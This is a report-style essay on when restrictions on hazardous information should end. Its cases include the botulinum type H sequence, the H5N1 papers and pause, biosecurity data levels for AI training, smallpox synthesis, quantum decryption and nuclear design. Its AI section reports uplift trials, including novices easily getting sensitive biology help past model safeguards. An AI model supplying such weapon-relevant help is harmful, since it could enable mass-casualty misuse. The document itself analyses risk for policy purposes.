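The obvious reason not to share is that every extra laboratory is another place for a leak. A simple model suggests that this worry is weaker than it looks if the secrecy ends as soon as somebody succeeds. Suppose each laboratory with the strain finds an effective antitoxin at a constant rate λ and leaks the sequence at a constant rate μ, and that *n* laboratories work independently. The chance that a leak comes before the antitoxin is

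*n*μ / (*n*μ + *n*λ) = μ / (μ + λ).

If each laboratory has a 30% chance of success and a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance that a leak comes first is about 3%, however many laboratories have the strain. But a single laboratory needs about 1.9 years for an even chance of success, while five need less than five months. Real laboratories duplicate some of each other's work, so five would not be five times as fast, and the fifth may be less careful than the first. The model supports sharing with a few well-run laboratories, which is roughly what Keim wanted, but gives little support for sharing with hundreds.

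The sequence was also less secure in California than it seemed, because the department is a public body. Arnon warned the journal's editors that anyone could request the sequence under the state's public records law. His team deleted emails that might contain sensitive information and kept the sequence off computer hard drives. The department later defended itself by saying that it did not usually deal with national security questions, saw no immediate threat, and chose to proceed carefully.

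Caution would have been much easier to justify if the stockpiled antitoxin had failed. Even then, the case for sharing the strain with government laboratories would have been at least as strong, because someone would have had to develop a new antitoxin.

### The H5N1 influenza dispute

Two years earlier, biologists had argued over a more frightening discovery about H5N1, a bird flu that has killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each submitted a paper describing an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for people.

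The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of independent experts, advised the US government that the papers should appear without the details that would let others repeat the work. In December 2011 the government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out those details, as CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported. Officials intended to give the full papers to selected scientists who needed them, but had not yet worked out how.

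Casadevall and colleagues, several of whom sat on the board at some point, write that the board learned after several months that export-control rules and other obstacles required the journals to publish all of the research or none of it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces the problem to a 1985 presidential directive that in effect left American scientists with a choice between open publication and classification. Classification was not practical because two university teams had already done the work in the open.

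At the end of March 2012 the board reversed its advice. It voted to publish revised versions of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the board's official reasons were that the revised papers did not seem to allow immediate misuse and that new evidence suggested knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains in nature. The board did not describe this evidence. CTV News reported that one member later said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction, so the legal obstacle probably mattered at least as much as any change in the danger. Both papers appeared in full by June.

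In those few months, the board's view of the benefits changed and its preferred form of restriction turned out to be unavailable, but no new defence had made the information safer. Redacting the two papers might not have been enough for long anyway, since by the end of 2013 journals had published in full at least two more papers on laboratory changes to avian flu viruses, one of them co-written by Kawaoka. Secrecy would also have done harm if the virus was evolving towards human transmission by itself. Lewis and colleagues suggest counting nature as one of the "bad actors" here, because withholding the mutations makes a natural outbreak harder to anticipate.

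### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, while the board was still deliberating, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. The pause restricted the production of new information, and it stayed in place after the two disputed papers came out.

The pause was meant to give researchers time to explain the benefits of the work and their safety measures, and to give governments time to review their policies. In February, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting recommended continuing it until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for further research. The restriction would now end after an event instead of on a fixed date, but nobody had said which authorities, or how many, had to decide.

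By October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka were arguing in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that it was unreasonable to wait for every country. On 23 January 2013, after 369 days, 40 scientists declared the pause over in a letter, *Transmission Studies Resume For Avian Flu* (Kiselev, Mettenleiter and colleagues, 2013). They said the pause's aims had been met "in some countries" and nearly met in others, and told colleagues in countries without a decision, including the United States, not to restart yet. Two days later, Collins and Fauci (2013) confirmed in *Statement of Drs. Collins and Fauci concerning intention to lift moratorium* that US-funded researchers would wait for new federal rules on which experiments to fund.

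Most of the changes during the year were in policy. The US government adopted rules for overseeing research that could be misused, and the WHO issued safety guidance. Canada decided that such viruses belonged in laboratories with the highest level of containment, while a Dutch commission judged that the somewhat lower level in Rotterdam was still adequate. The pause was meant to allow these reviews, so it did achieve something. But developing a vaccine or drug was not among its aims, and its end did not mean that a defence existed.

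Critics said the harder questions were no closer to being settled than they had been a year before. In CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board who supported the research, complained that there was still no safe way to share sensitive results with only the people who needed them. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. *Nature*, which had published Kawaoka's paper, also said in an editorial that an independent analysis was still lacking. Ebright's complaint is hard to dismiss because the scientists who declared the pause a success were those whose work it had stopped.

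### Biosecurity Data Levels

The newest proposal of this kind concerns the data used to train AI models. Some biological models learn from genetic sequences much as a language model learns from text. They can help design vaccines and treatments, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from them.

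| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below; the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Traits that matter for outbreaks in animals and for spread to new species | Only users with verified identities |
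| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist treatment | Only approved uses |
| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance, with the tightest monitoring |

At the upper levels, scientists would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that somebody has checked. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. A system like this might have solved the problem that defeated the H5N1 redactions, which was how to let some scientists see a result without publishing it.

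Under the proposal, an independent board would write the rules and revisit them regularly, because both AI and biology change quickly. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would have to check the classification within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body. In the experience of Bloomfield and colleagues, the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data, which lack such guarantees, can take months to answer, and scientists find it difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposal gives oversight to a body other than the NIH because the NIH funds much of the research it oversees.

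### Why only new data?

The rules would apply only to newly created data because, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* points out, nobody can recall data already on the open web. Those older data could still be dangerous. If a developer could train a highly dangerous model on them, restricting new data would achieve little, so the proposal is worthwhile only if laboratories have yet to produce much of the data that such a model would need.

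Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most dangerous abilities to depend on experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, which are expensive and require expertise. They think a list of sequences is much less informative. They admit this is an assumption. Several existing models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and if larger models can learn the rest in the same way, the levels would need revision.

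There is better evidence that leaving out viral data weakens a model. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, excluded viral proteins from its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, and it did poorly on predictions about viruses that infect people. When some of the researchers who made the proposal trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, it became better at predicting sequences from other human viruses not included in that training.

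The Evo 2 result supports the proposal and also shows its main weakness. Viral data clearly matter to the model, but anyone with the model and the missing data can put much of the knowledge back, and the sequences in this experiment already existed. A rule for new data would not have kept them from anybody. (Developers of language models face a similar problem when they filter dangerous documents out of training data.)

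The tests also measured predictions on a computer, and a model that predicts viruses better does not necessarily help anyone make a virus. They also do not show which kinds of data matter most, which the five levels are supposed to reflect. Bloomfield and colleagues call the evidence early and want researchers to test the effect of particular datasets. A model that is worse at predicting viruses is presumably also worse at helping to design vaccines, so the same results measure some of the harm the restriction does.

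### The COVID-19 objection

That cost would be highest at the start of a pandemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, applies it to early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the results to design vaccines before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work would probably have been in level 3 or 4. Even the genome would apparently have been in level 1, where users need permission and leave a record.

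Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift controls on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save many lives. But according to the post, somebody would have had to declare the exception in January 2020, when nobody knew how far the virus would spread and the responsible committee might not have met. A delay of a few weeks could have slowed work on vaccines, tests and forecasts.

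An automatic exception, triggered for example when a national health agency reported that a new virus was spreading between people, would answer most of this objection. But it would sometimes lift the controls on data about an outbreak that soon died out. Officials could not undo that mistake by restoring the controls, because other people would already have copied the data.

The outbreak exception therefore works differently from the promise to release the botulinum sequence. An antitoxin makes a sequence less dangerous, whereas an outbreak makes secrecy more harmful and leaves the data at least as useful to an attacker as before. Releasing the data can still be right because more people now need them for defence, but nobody should take the release as evidence that the danger has passed.

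### Choosing the event that ends a restriction

If a restriction is set to end with an event, people must be able to observe that event, the event must be able to happen while the restriction is in force, and someone other than the holder of the information must judge whether it has happened. The three cases met these conditions to different degrees.

| Restriction | Event meant to end it | Could outsiders observe it? | Could it happen under the restriction? | Who judged it? |
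|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type H sequence | An effective antitoxin exists | Not without the strain | Hardly, while California kept the strain | California at first, then federal agencies |
| H5N1 pause, as extended | Authorities settle the safety conditions | Partly; nobody said how many countries were enough | Yes | The researchers who had paused |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | A significant, ongoing outbreak | Yes, but perhaps late | Yes | An independent board or expert panel |

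An event is observable only if people agree in advance on a standard for it. "An effective antitoxin" doesn't specify how effective the antitoxin must be. *Immunological Characterization and Neutralizing Ability of Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Botulinum Neurotoxin Type H* (Fan, Barash and colleagues, 2016) shows that the discoverers of type H still thought doctors needed more potent antitoxins against it. If they had kept control of the sequence, they could have argued that it was too early to release it. It also matters whether the defence has reached the people who need it. An antitoxin that exists in only one laboratory protects the public about as well as a software patch that nobody has installed. The antitoxin that worked against type H, however, was already in the national stockpile.

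A restriction that lasts until some event occurs can only end if the people who could bring that event about have what they need. For type H, that meant giving the strain to the CDC at the start and making the first milestone a test of existing antitoxins, with a new one to be developed only if those failed. The original condition skipped the test. A deadline for the test would also have helped, because a laboratory can promise to run an experiment by a certain date but can't promise to find a cure.

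Even with good motives, the holder is a poor judge of when to lift the restriction. It will be blamed much more for misuse of the information than for a delayed treatment, and it may have rivals who want the same data. Keim suggested letting a third party with no stake in the research handle such data, or adding a sunset clause that forces their eventual release. A neutral party can recognise when a defence exists, but if none is ever developed, the restriction never ends. A sunset clause guarantees an end, but it could release the sequence of a toxin that nobody can treat, after cheaper DNA synthesis has enabled more people to make it. A compromise is to require the neutral party to review the restriction on a fixed date if no defence exists by then, and to publish its reasons for any extension.

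## Why some old information is still dangerous

A burglar who works out how to open a make of lock without the code can use that method on any lock of that make until the last one is scrapped, whereas a stolen code opens only one lock and stops working once the owner changes it.

Passwords, patrol routes and flaws in a single program are information about particular things, which becomes outdated when somebody changes those things. Knowledge of how nature works, or of how to make a kind of thing, is general and does not become outdated in this way. A practical test is whether anybody could make the information false.

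Many documents contain both information that soon goes out of date and information that stays dangerous for much longer. A stolen report on a power station might name the engineers on duty and also explain how stations of that design fail. The names will be useless in a year or two, but the explanation will remain accurate as long as anyone runs such a station. A description of a software flaw stops being useful against each computer that installs the patch, but a reader may still learn from it to look for the same mistake in other programs. An official who sets a document's release date by the part that goes out of date soonest will release the rest too early.

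Since general knowledge stays valid, its danger depends on who has it and what they can do with it. Cheaper tools, later publications and neglected defences can all make it more dangerous, and smallpox is an example of all three.

### Smallpox and horsepox

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. An American and a Russian laboratory kept samples of the virus, which they planned to destroy. In the early 1990s, scientists in both countries sequenced the virus's genome so that research could continue without the samples. They published the sequence, which is about 186,000 genetic letters long. The published sequence still exists, and so do the samples, because governments kept postponing their destruction.

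Publishing the smallpox genome looked safe because nobody could build a virus from so long a sequence. The first virus that scientists built from its published sequence, in 2002, was poliovirus, whose genome is about 25 times shorter. In January 2018, a University of Alberta team published an account of building horsepox, whose genome is slightly longer than that of smallpox. The project reportedly cost about $100,000.

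The Alberta team hoped to develop horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine. It also argued that specialists already knew this kind of synthesis was possible and that governments should plan for it. Other journals had rejected the paper before PLOS ONE published it, and a PLOS ONE committee thought its benefits outweighed the risks. Critics such as Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar, replied that the world already had good smallpox vaccines, so the paper made smallpox easier to recreate for very little benefit.

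The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast episode on dangerous biological data, points out that the smallpox sequence and the horsepox paper are both online. A reviewer who asked in 1994 whether anybody could misuse the sequence would have correctly concluded that nobody could. It would have been better to ask how long that would remain true, which turned out to be roughly a quarter of a century.

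A fixed-date restriction could have made the timing worse. A 20-year embargo that began in 1994 would have released the sequence in 2014, when the tools were nearly ready. If the cost of a technique halves every two years, a project that costs $10 million today will cost about $10,000 in 20 years. Information that only a government could use when an embargo began may therefore be usable by a small group when it ends.

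Countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox because the disease was gone and the vaccine occasionally caused serious harm, and most people now alive have never had it. Stopping was reasonable for a natural disease, but it left the population more vulnerable to a deliberate release each year. Some protection has since returned. After 2001 the United States bought enough vaccine for its whole population, and companies have developed drugs against the virus.

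A newer defence is to check who is ordering DNA. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes DNA synthesis as a critical chokepoint between digital information and physical organisms. Most large suppliers belong to a consortium, founded in 2009, that screens orders and customers. This makes an old sequence harder to use, even though it remains public. But the report warns that future benchtop machines could let people make DNA without placing an order, and that screening software may not recognise novel designs. Defences also depend on money and attention. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, notes that the Trump administration has cut some oversight and biodefence funding.

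### Encrypted messages that somebody has kept

Better tools can also expose details that their owners think are safe. Suppose a foreign ministry sends an encrypted message that names an informant. An eavesdropper who can't read it can store a copy and wait for a way to decrypt it. Most internet traffic relies on public-key encryption, and a large enough quantum computer would break the versions in common use. Switching to a stronger method would protect the ministry's future messages, but not the copies that others already have.

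Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it will take to change the encryption, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. There will be trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The ministry sends its last message under the old encryption *y* years from now, and that message has to stay secret for another *x* years. The old encryption therefore has to hold for *x* + *y* years. It has to hold for *x* years to protect the messages the ministry sends today, however quickly the changeover goes.

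Suppose it is the end of 2026 and the ministry wants its messages to stay secret for 25 years, the age at which most American secrets are due for automatic release. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in 2025 to finish the change by 2035, so *y* is nine. Adding the two gives 34 years, so the ministry is safe only if nobody breaks the old encryption before about 2060. The table shows which messages an eavesdropper could read while they were still sensitive.

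| Old encryption broken in | Messages exposed if the ministry switches by 2035 | Messages exposed if it switches by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2010 to 2035 | 2010 to 2030 |
| 2045 | 2020 to 2035 | 2020 to 2030 |
| 2055 | 2030 to 2035 | None |
| 2060 | None | None |

An earlier switch saves up to five years of messages, but in the first two rows much of the damage is already done.

Nobody knows *z*, and it can shrink without any progress in hardware. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a standard form of public-key encryption would take a quantum computer with 20 million qubits, its basic units. In 2025 Gidney found a method that needs fewer than a million and would finish within a week. That was still far beyond any machine of the time, but better mathematics had cut the number of qubits needed by a factor of 20 in six years. A ministry that can't estimate *z*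 can still use the inequality by asking how likely it is that someone will break the encryption before 2060. For a login code that expires in ten minutes, *x* is practically zero, so only the changeover matters.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The ministry's message starts out secret, but in the 1960s the American government wanted to know what a newcomer could do with nuclear information that was already public. In the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without using classified information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving records, officials called this the Nth Country Experiment because they worried about how many more countries would get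 the bomb.

To avoid helping by accident, the laboratory let the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a facial expression might have shown them that they were on the right track. They chose the more difficult of the two 1945 designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and finished it in December 1966 after about three person-years of work. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about as large as the one at Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

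They had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of later publications on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. Much of that literature had ordinary scientific and industrial uses. Each paper may have been harmless alone, but together they supplied what the government had tried to keep secret in 1945.

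The experiment is strong evidence that secrecy could not keep the design of a basic fission bomb from a capable government for long. It is much weaker evidence about terrorists or amateurs. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and they could also use Livermore's computers. They never built anything. According to the report's estimate, a country would need several hundred staff, and a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, to make the plutonium. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

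In *Briefing on Nth Country Study*, Robert Fulton of the State Department invited colleagues to hear about the project and told them the results had fairly serious implications for arms control. If a country can work out the design for itself, it makes sense to control materials and equipment instead.

The government still treats the experiment as sensitive. In the records that the National Security Archive published in 2025, reviewers had blanked out the list of sources that the physicists used, although every item on it was public when they read it. This is easier to defend than it sounds. A newcomer has to find the few useful publications among many thousands, and the list would do most of that work. (The reviewers were applying the law described earlier, under which even privately created bomb designs are secret from birth.)

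### Skills that nobody wrote down

Frank also doubted that a thief could pass on how to build an atomic bomb in a few pages of stolen blueprints. He told his audiences that most technical people would think it much harder to transfer understanding than facts. Sociologists call this missing understanding tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully put into words.

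Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for the importance of tacit knowledge in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The weapons designers they interviewed described their work as a matter of judgement, such as knowing which approximations to trust and when a small change would matter. Designers learned this from tests and from years of working with experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the laboratories stopped designing and testing weapons, this knowledge would disappear as the designers retired, even if every document survived. Nuclear weapons would then be partly "uninvented", because later scientists would have to reinvent part of the technology instead of copying it.

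Countries that received help from spies or allies still took years to build a bomb, which suggests that building one takes skill as well as information. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's description of the American design in 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949. However, Soviet engineers also had to build reactors and produce plutonium during those years, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from a lack of skill.

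A later American case is clearer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that the country's nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish an old warhead. The agency had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Recovering the knowledge took years. Staff found that the original material had depended on an impurity that their cleaner new process removed. The first producers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded it.

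The experiment and the sociologists' argument are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. Dobson and Selden showed that good physicists can recover a design from general knowledge, but they stopped before the stage where Fogbank became a problem. MacKenzie and Spinardi give good reasons to think that a design is not enough, and that the skill to carry it out lasts perhaps one working generation. But the Fogbank makers did recover their process, so losing a skill seems to delay the danger more than remove it permanently.

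A weapon can be uninvented only if everybody stops practising the skills needed to make it. Hardly anyone has a peaceful reason to practise designing nuclear warheads, but thousands of biology laboratories use the same basic techniques every day to develop medicines, and each new student renews the skill. Biological weapons are therefore much harder to uninvent, and most of the protection against them comes from untrained people's lack of skill.

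### Whether AI makes old knowledge usable

AI models might remove that protection. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic told the New York Times that their chatbots' answers reflect publicly available information and do not enable real-world harm, according to SFist. The first claim is mostly true but does not establish the second, since Livermore's list of sources was public information too. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, contrasts getting everything in one answer to a single question with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". A chatbot can also provide information the user did not know to look for. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested one, told the Times that it was answering questions he hadn't thought to ask.

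Researchers measure how much this helps by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. The difference is called uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had a version of Claude without safeguards, and outside graders scored the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could change these figures considerably, and a better plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

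A larger trial gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

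The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts without AI scored 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices evidently did not know how to use the models well or when to believe them.

These problems had written answers, and being able to answer a question about an experiment doesn't necessarily mean being able to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work itself. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. A randomly chosen half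 could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off, while the other half had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated a 1.4-fold uplift, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further through each task, even if they did not finish.

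This rules out a very large effect from those models on those tasks, but not a moderate one. The planners had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

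The disappointing performance surprised people because a leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own specialities, according to a post by one of the researchers (METR, 2026). One explanation is tacit knowledge. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how someone handles the equipment. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to find it less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

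The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for the task in which wrong choices on a computer could ruin the later manual work. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose suitable materials, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded in the laboratory. But many had requested both right and wrong materials and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41%.

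Wrong advice and poor manual skill both seem to explain why people failed, and better models will correct the advice sooner than they make up for the lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and that they cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. They are probably right, although 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and those who chose correctly may have been more capable than the rest to begin with.

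Complete novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology could benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern on one task and did not find it, but 84% of their participants scored in the bottom third of the biology experience scale.

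Developers have to decide on safeguards before these questions are settled. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 and asked for more tests with human participants. It reports that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. This assumption is more pessimistic than the 2025 laboratory results, but it is reasonable because the models have changed so much since then.

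The standard of comparison is also changing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus. The trial compared the company's new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. This kind of comparison can help a company decide whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but it cannot measure how much more usable the old literature has become since people had only a search engine, because both groups had an AI model.

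## Choosing how long a restriction should last

A restriction on information should last only while it prevents more harm than it causes. The model below estimates when that stops being true. It is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

### A model of the end date

Suppose the holder of some hazardous information is thinking of releasing it after t years. The harm that release would add per year is

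h(t) = H × V(t) × E(t) × U(t) × M(t).

H is the yearly harm from releasing the information at the start. V is the chance that the information is still valid, and E is the chance that it is still exclusive. U is the share of the original targets that still have no defence, and M is how many times easier misuse has become. The formula includes E because h measures only the harm that release would add, and release adds little if the likely misusers already have the information.

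If the restriction costs c units a year, another year of it is worthwhile as long as h is greater than c. Suppose H is 100 units a year and c is 10. Validity has a half-life of two years, exclusivity has a half-life of one year, and nothing else changes. Release is harmful only while the information is both current and exclusive, so the two expiry rates add:

0.693/2 + 0.693/1 = 1.040 per year.

This gives a joint half-life of 0.693/1.040 years, or eight months. The harm has to fall to a tenth of its starting value, which takes

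t = ln(100/10) / 1.040 ≈ 2.2 years.

If misuse also becomes twice as easy every two years, this cancels the effect of the information going stale. Only the loss of exclusivity still reduces the harm, and the restriction should last 3.3 years. If misuse becomes twice as easy every eight months, the harm from release stays at 100 units a year and the restriction never ends.

| Change to the example | Time for the harm to halve | Restriction should end after |
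|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Starting harm of 1,000 units a year | 8 months | 4.4 years |
| Half of the undefended targets gain a defence each year | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| Misuse twice as easy every 2 years | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Misuse twice as easy every 8 months | Never | Never |

Making the information ten times as harmful only doubles the length of the restriction, because the harm still halves every eight months.

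The answer of 2.2 years applies to a holder who never checks whether misusers have the secret. If a reviewer somehow establishes at that point that none of them has it yet, E is 1 again and release would add about 46 units of harm a year, so the restriction should continue for another year and a half before the next check. If the reviewer finds that the misusers already have the secret, the restriction should end at once.

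### Where the model fails

The calculation assumes the factors are independent, but often they are not. If the owners of a set of door codes change them only after learning of a leak, every code that is still exclusive also still works. Multiplying V by E then counts each change twice, and the correct answer is 3.3 years instead of 2.2. The burden of secrecy may also fall with age, since researchers have less use for stale information. If it also halved every eight months, as the harm does, the harm would always be ten times the burden and the restriction would never end, however small both became.

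The rates are also usually unknown. If the half-life of exclusivity is equally likely to be one year or ten, a holder who averages the two expiry rates would end the restriction after 3.2 years. One who averages the expected harm instead would end it after 4.1 years, because the longest-lasting secrets account for most of the remaining harm.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest case for the model. An expected harm of 100 units a year could mean a steady loss of 100, or a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing 100 million. The model treats these alike, although a society can recover from the first much more easily. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance from experience, so an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. That error moves the end date by 4.4 years if the harm halves every eight months, and by 133 years if it halves every 20 years. The model is therefore least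 useful for durable knowledge that could cause a disaster, which is what people most want to restrict.

### What makes each factor large or small

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) tries to explain when programmers are right that there is "no security through obscurity" and when the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right instead. Swire compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Publishing an army's plans helps the enemy and does little for the army, because its commanders can already tell their own side what to do. Publishing the code of a widely used program may help attackers very little, because they can find its flaws anyway, and it lets many outsiders help with repairs. Swire called disclosure that helps both sides "information sharing" and disclosure that helps neither "the public domain". He later argued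 that secrets were lasting for less time.

In the model, easy and repeated attempts shorten the half-life of exclusivity. Secrecy works best against a first attack, before the attackers have had a chance to learn. Hackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program again and again, so they soon find out what its owner is hiding.

The half-life of hazardous information is hard to estimate. In *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004), Adam Shostack objected that defenders who underestimate how much attackers learn from each attempt will make bad decisions. He added that nobody really knows how well information circulates underground. Swire agreed in a comment that the amount attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

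*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists more specific influences, most of which correspond to a factor in the model. Exclusivity depends on whether attackers could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from one another. Ease of misuse depends on whether attackers can understand the publication and have whatever else they need to misuse it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

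The share of undefended targets depends on whether a defence exists and how quickly it can spread. A software company can often write a patch in weeks and send it to every user over the internet. But in 2003, a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only simple and complete remedy the researcher knew of was to give up master keys, so building owners would have had to replace their locks one by one. For some knowledge, hardly any defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge design helps a country make material for a bomb but does not help anyone build a better shelter.

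Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often more like the lock problem than the software problem. Criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone, and it is hard to stop people from trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ignore this argument and ask what they would want their whole field to do. This is sensible advice for estimating exclusivity. If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to, the prediction comes true only because they all made it. Exclusivity does end, however, once a colleague has actually published.

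### The argument from irreversibility

Because nobody can take back a released fact, many people conclude that it is better to wait too long than to release too early. The first example partly supports this view. If the restriction ends on time, its burden and all the later harm total about 32 units. Ending it a year early adds 7.6 units, and ending it a year late adds 3.8. When the error is two years, releasing too early adds about four times as much as releasing too late.

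This does not justify keeping the secret forever. Releasing it on the first day would cause about 96 units of harm. A restriction longer than 9.6 years would do more harm than that, so it would be worse than no restriction.

Irreversibility matters much more when misuse is getting easier. Suppose some information would do one unit of harm a year today, because almost nobody can use it, but the figure doubles every two years. Suppose also that restricting it does 10 units of harm a year. A holder who compares only today's figures would release the information at once. But its yearly harm would pass 10 units in less than seven years, and its total harm over 20 years would be about 2,950 units, against 200 from the restriction. Scientists who published the smallpox genome in the 1990s were in roughly this position. A holder should therefore release information only if the harm from release will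 stay below the harm from restriction, which requires a forecast.

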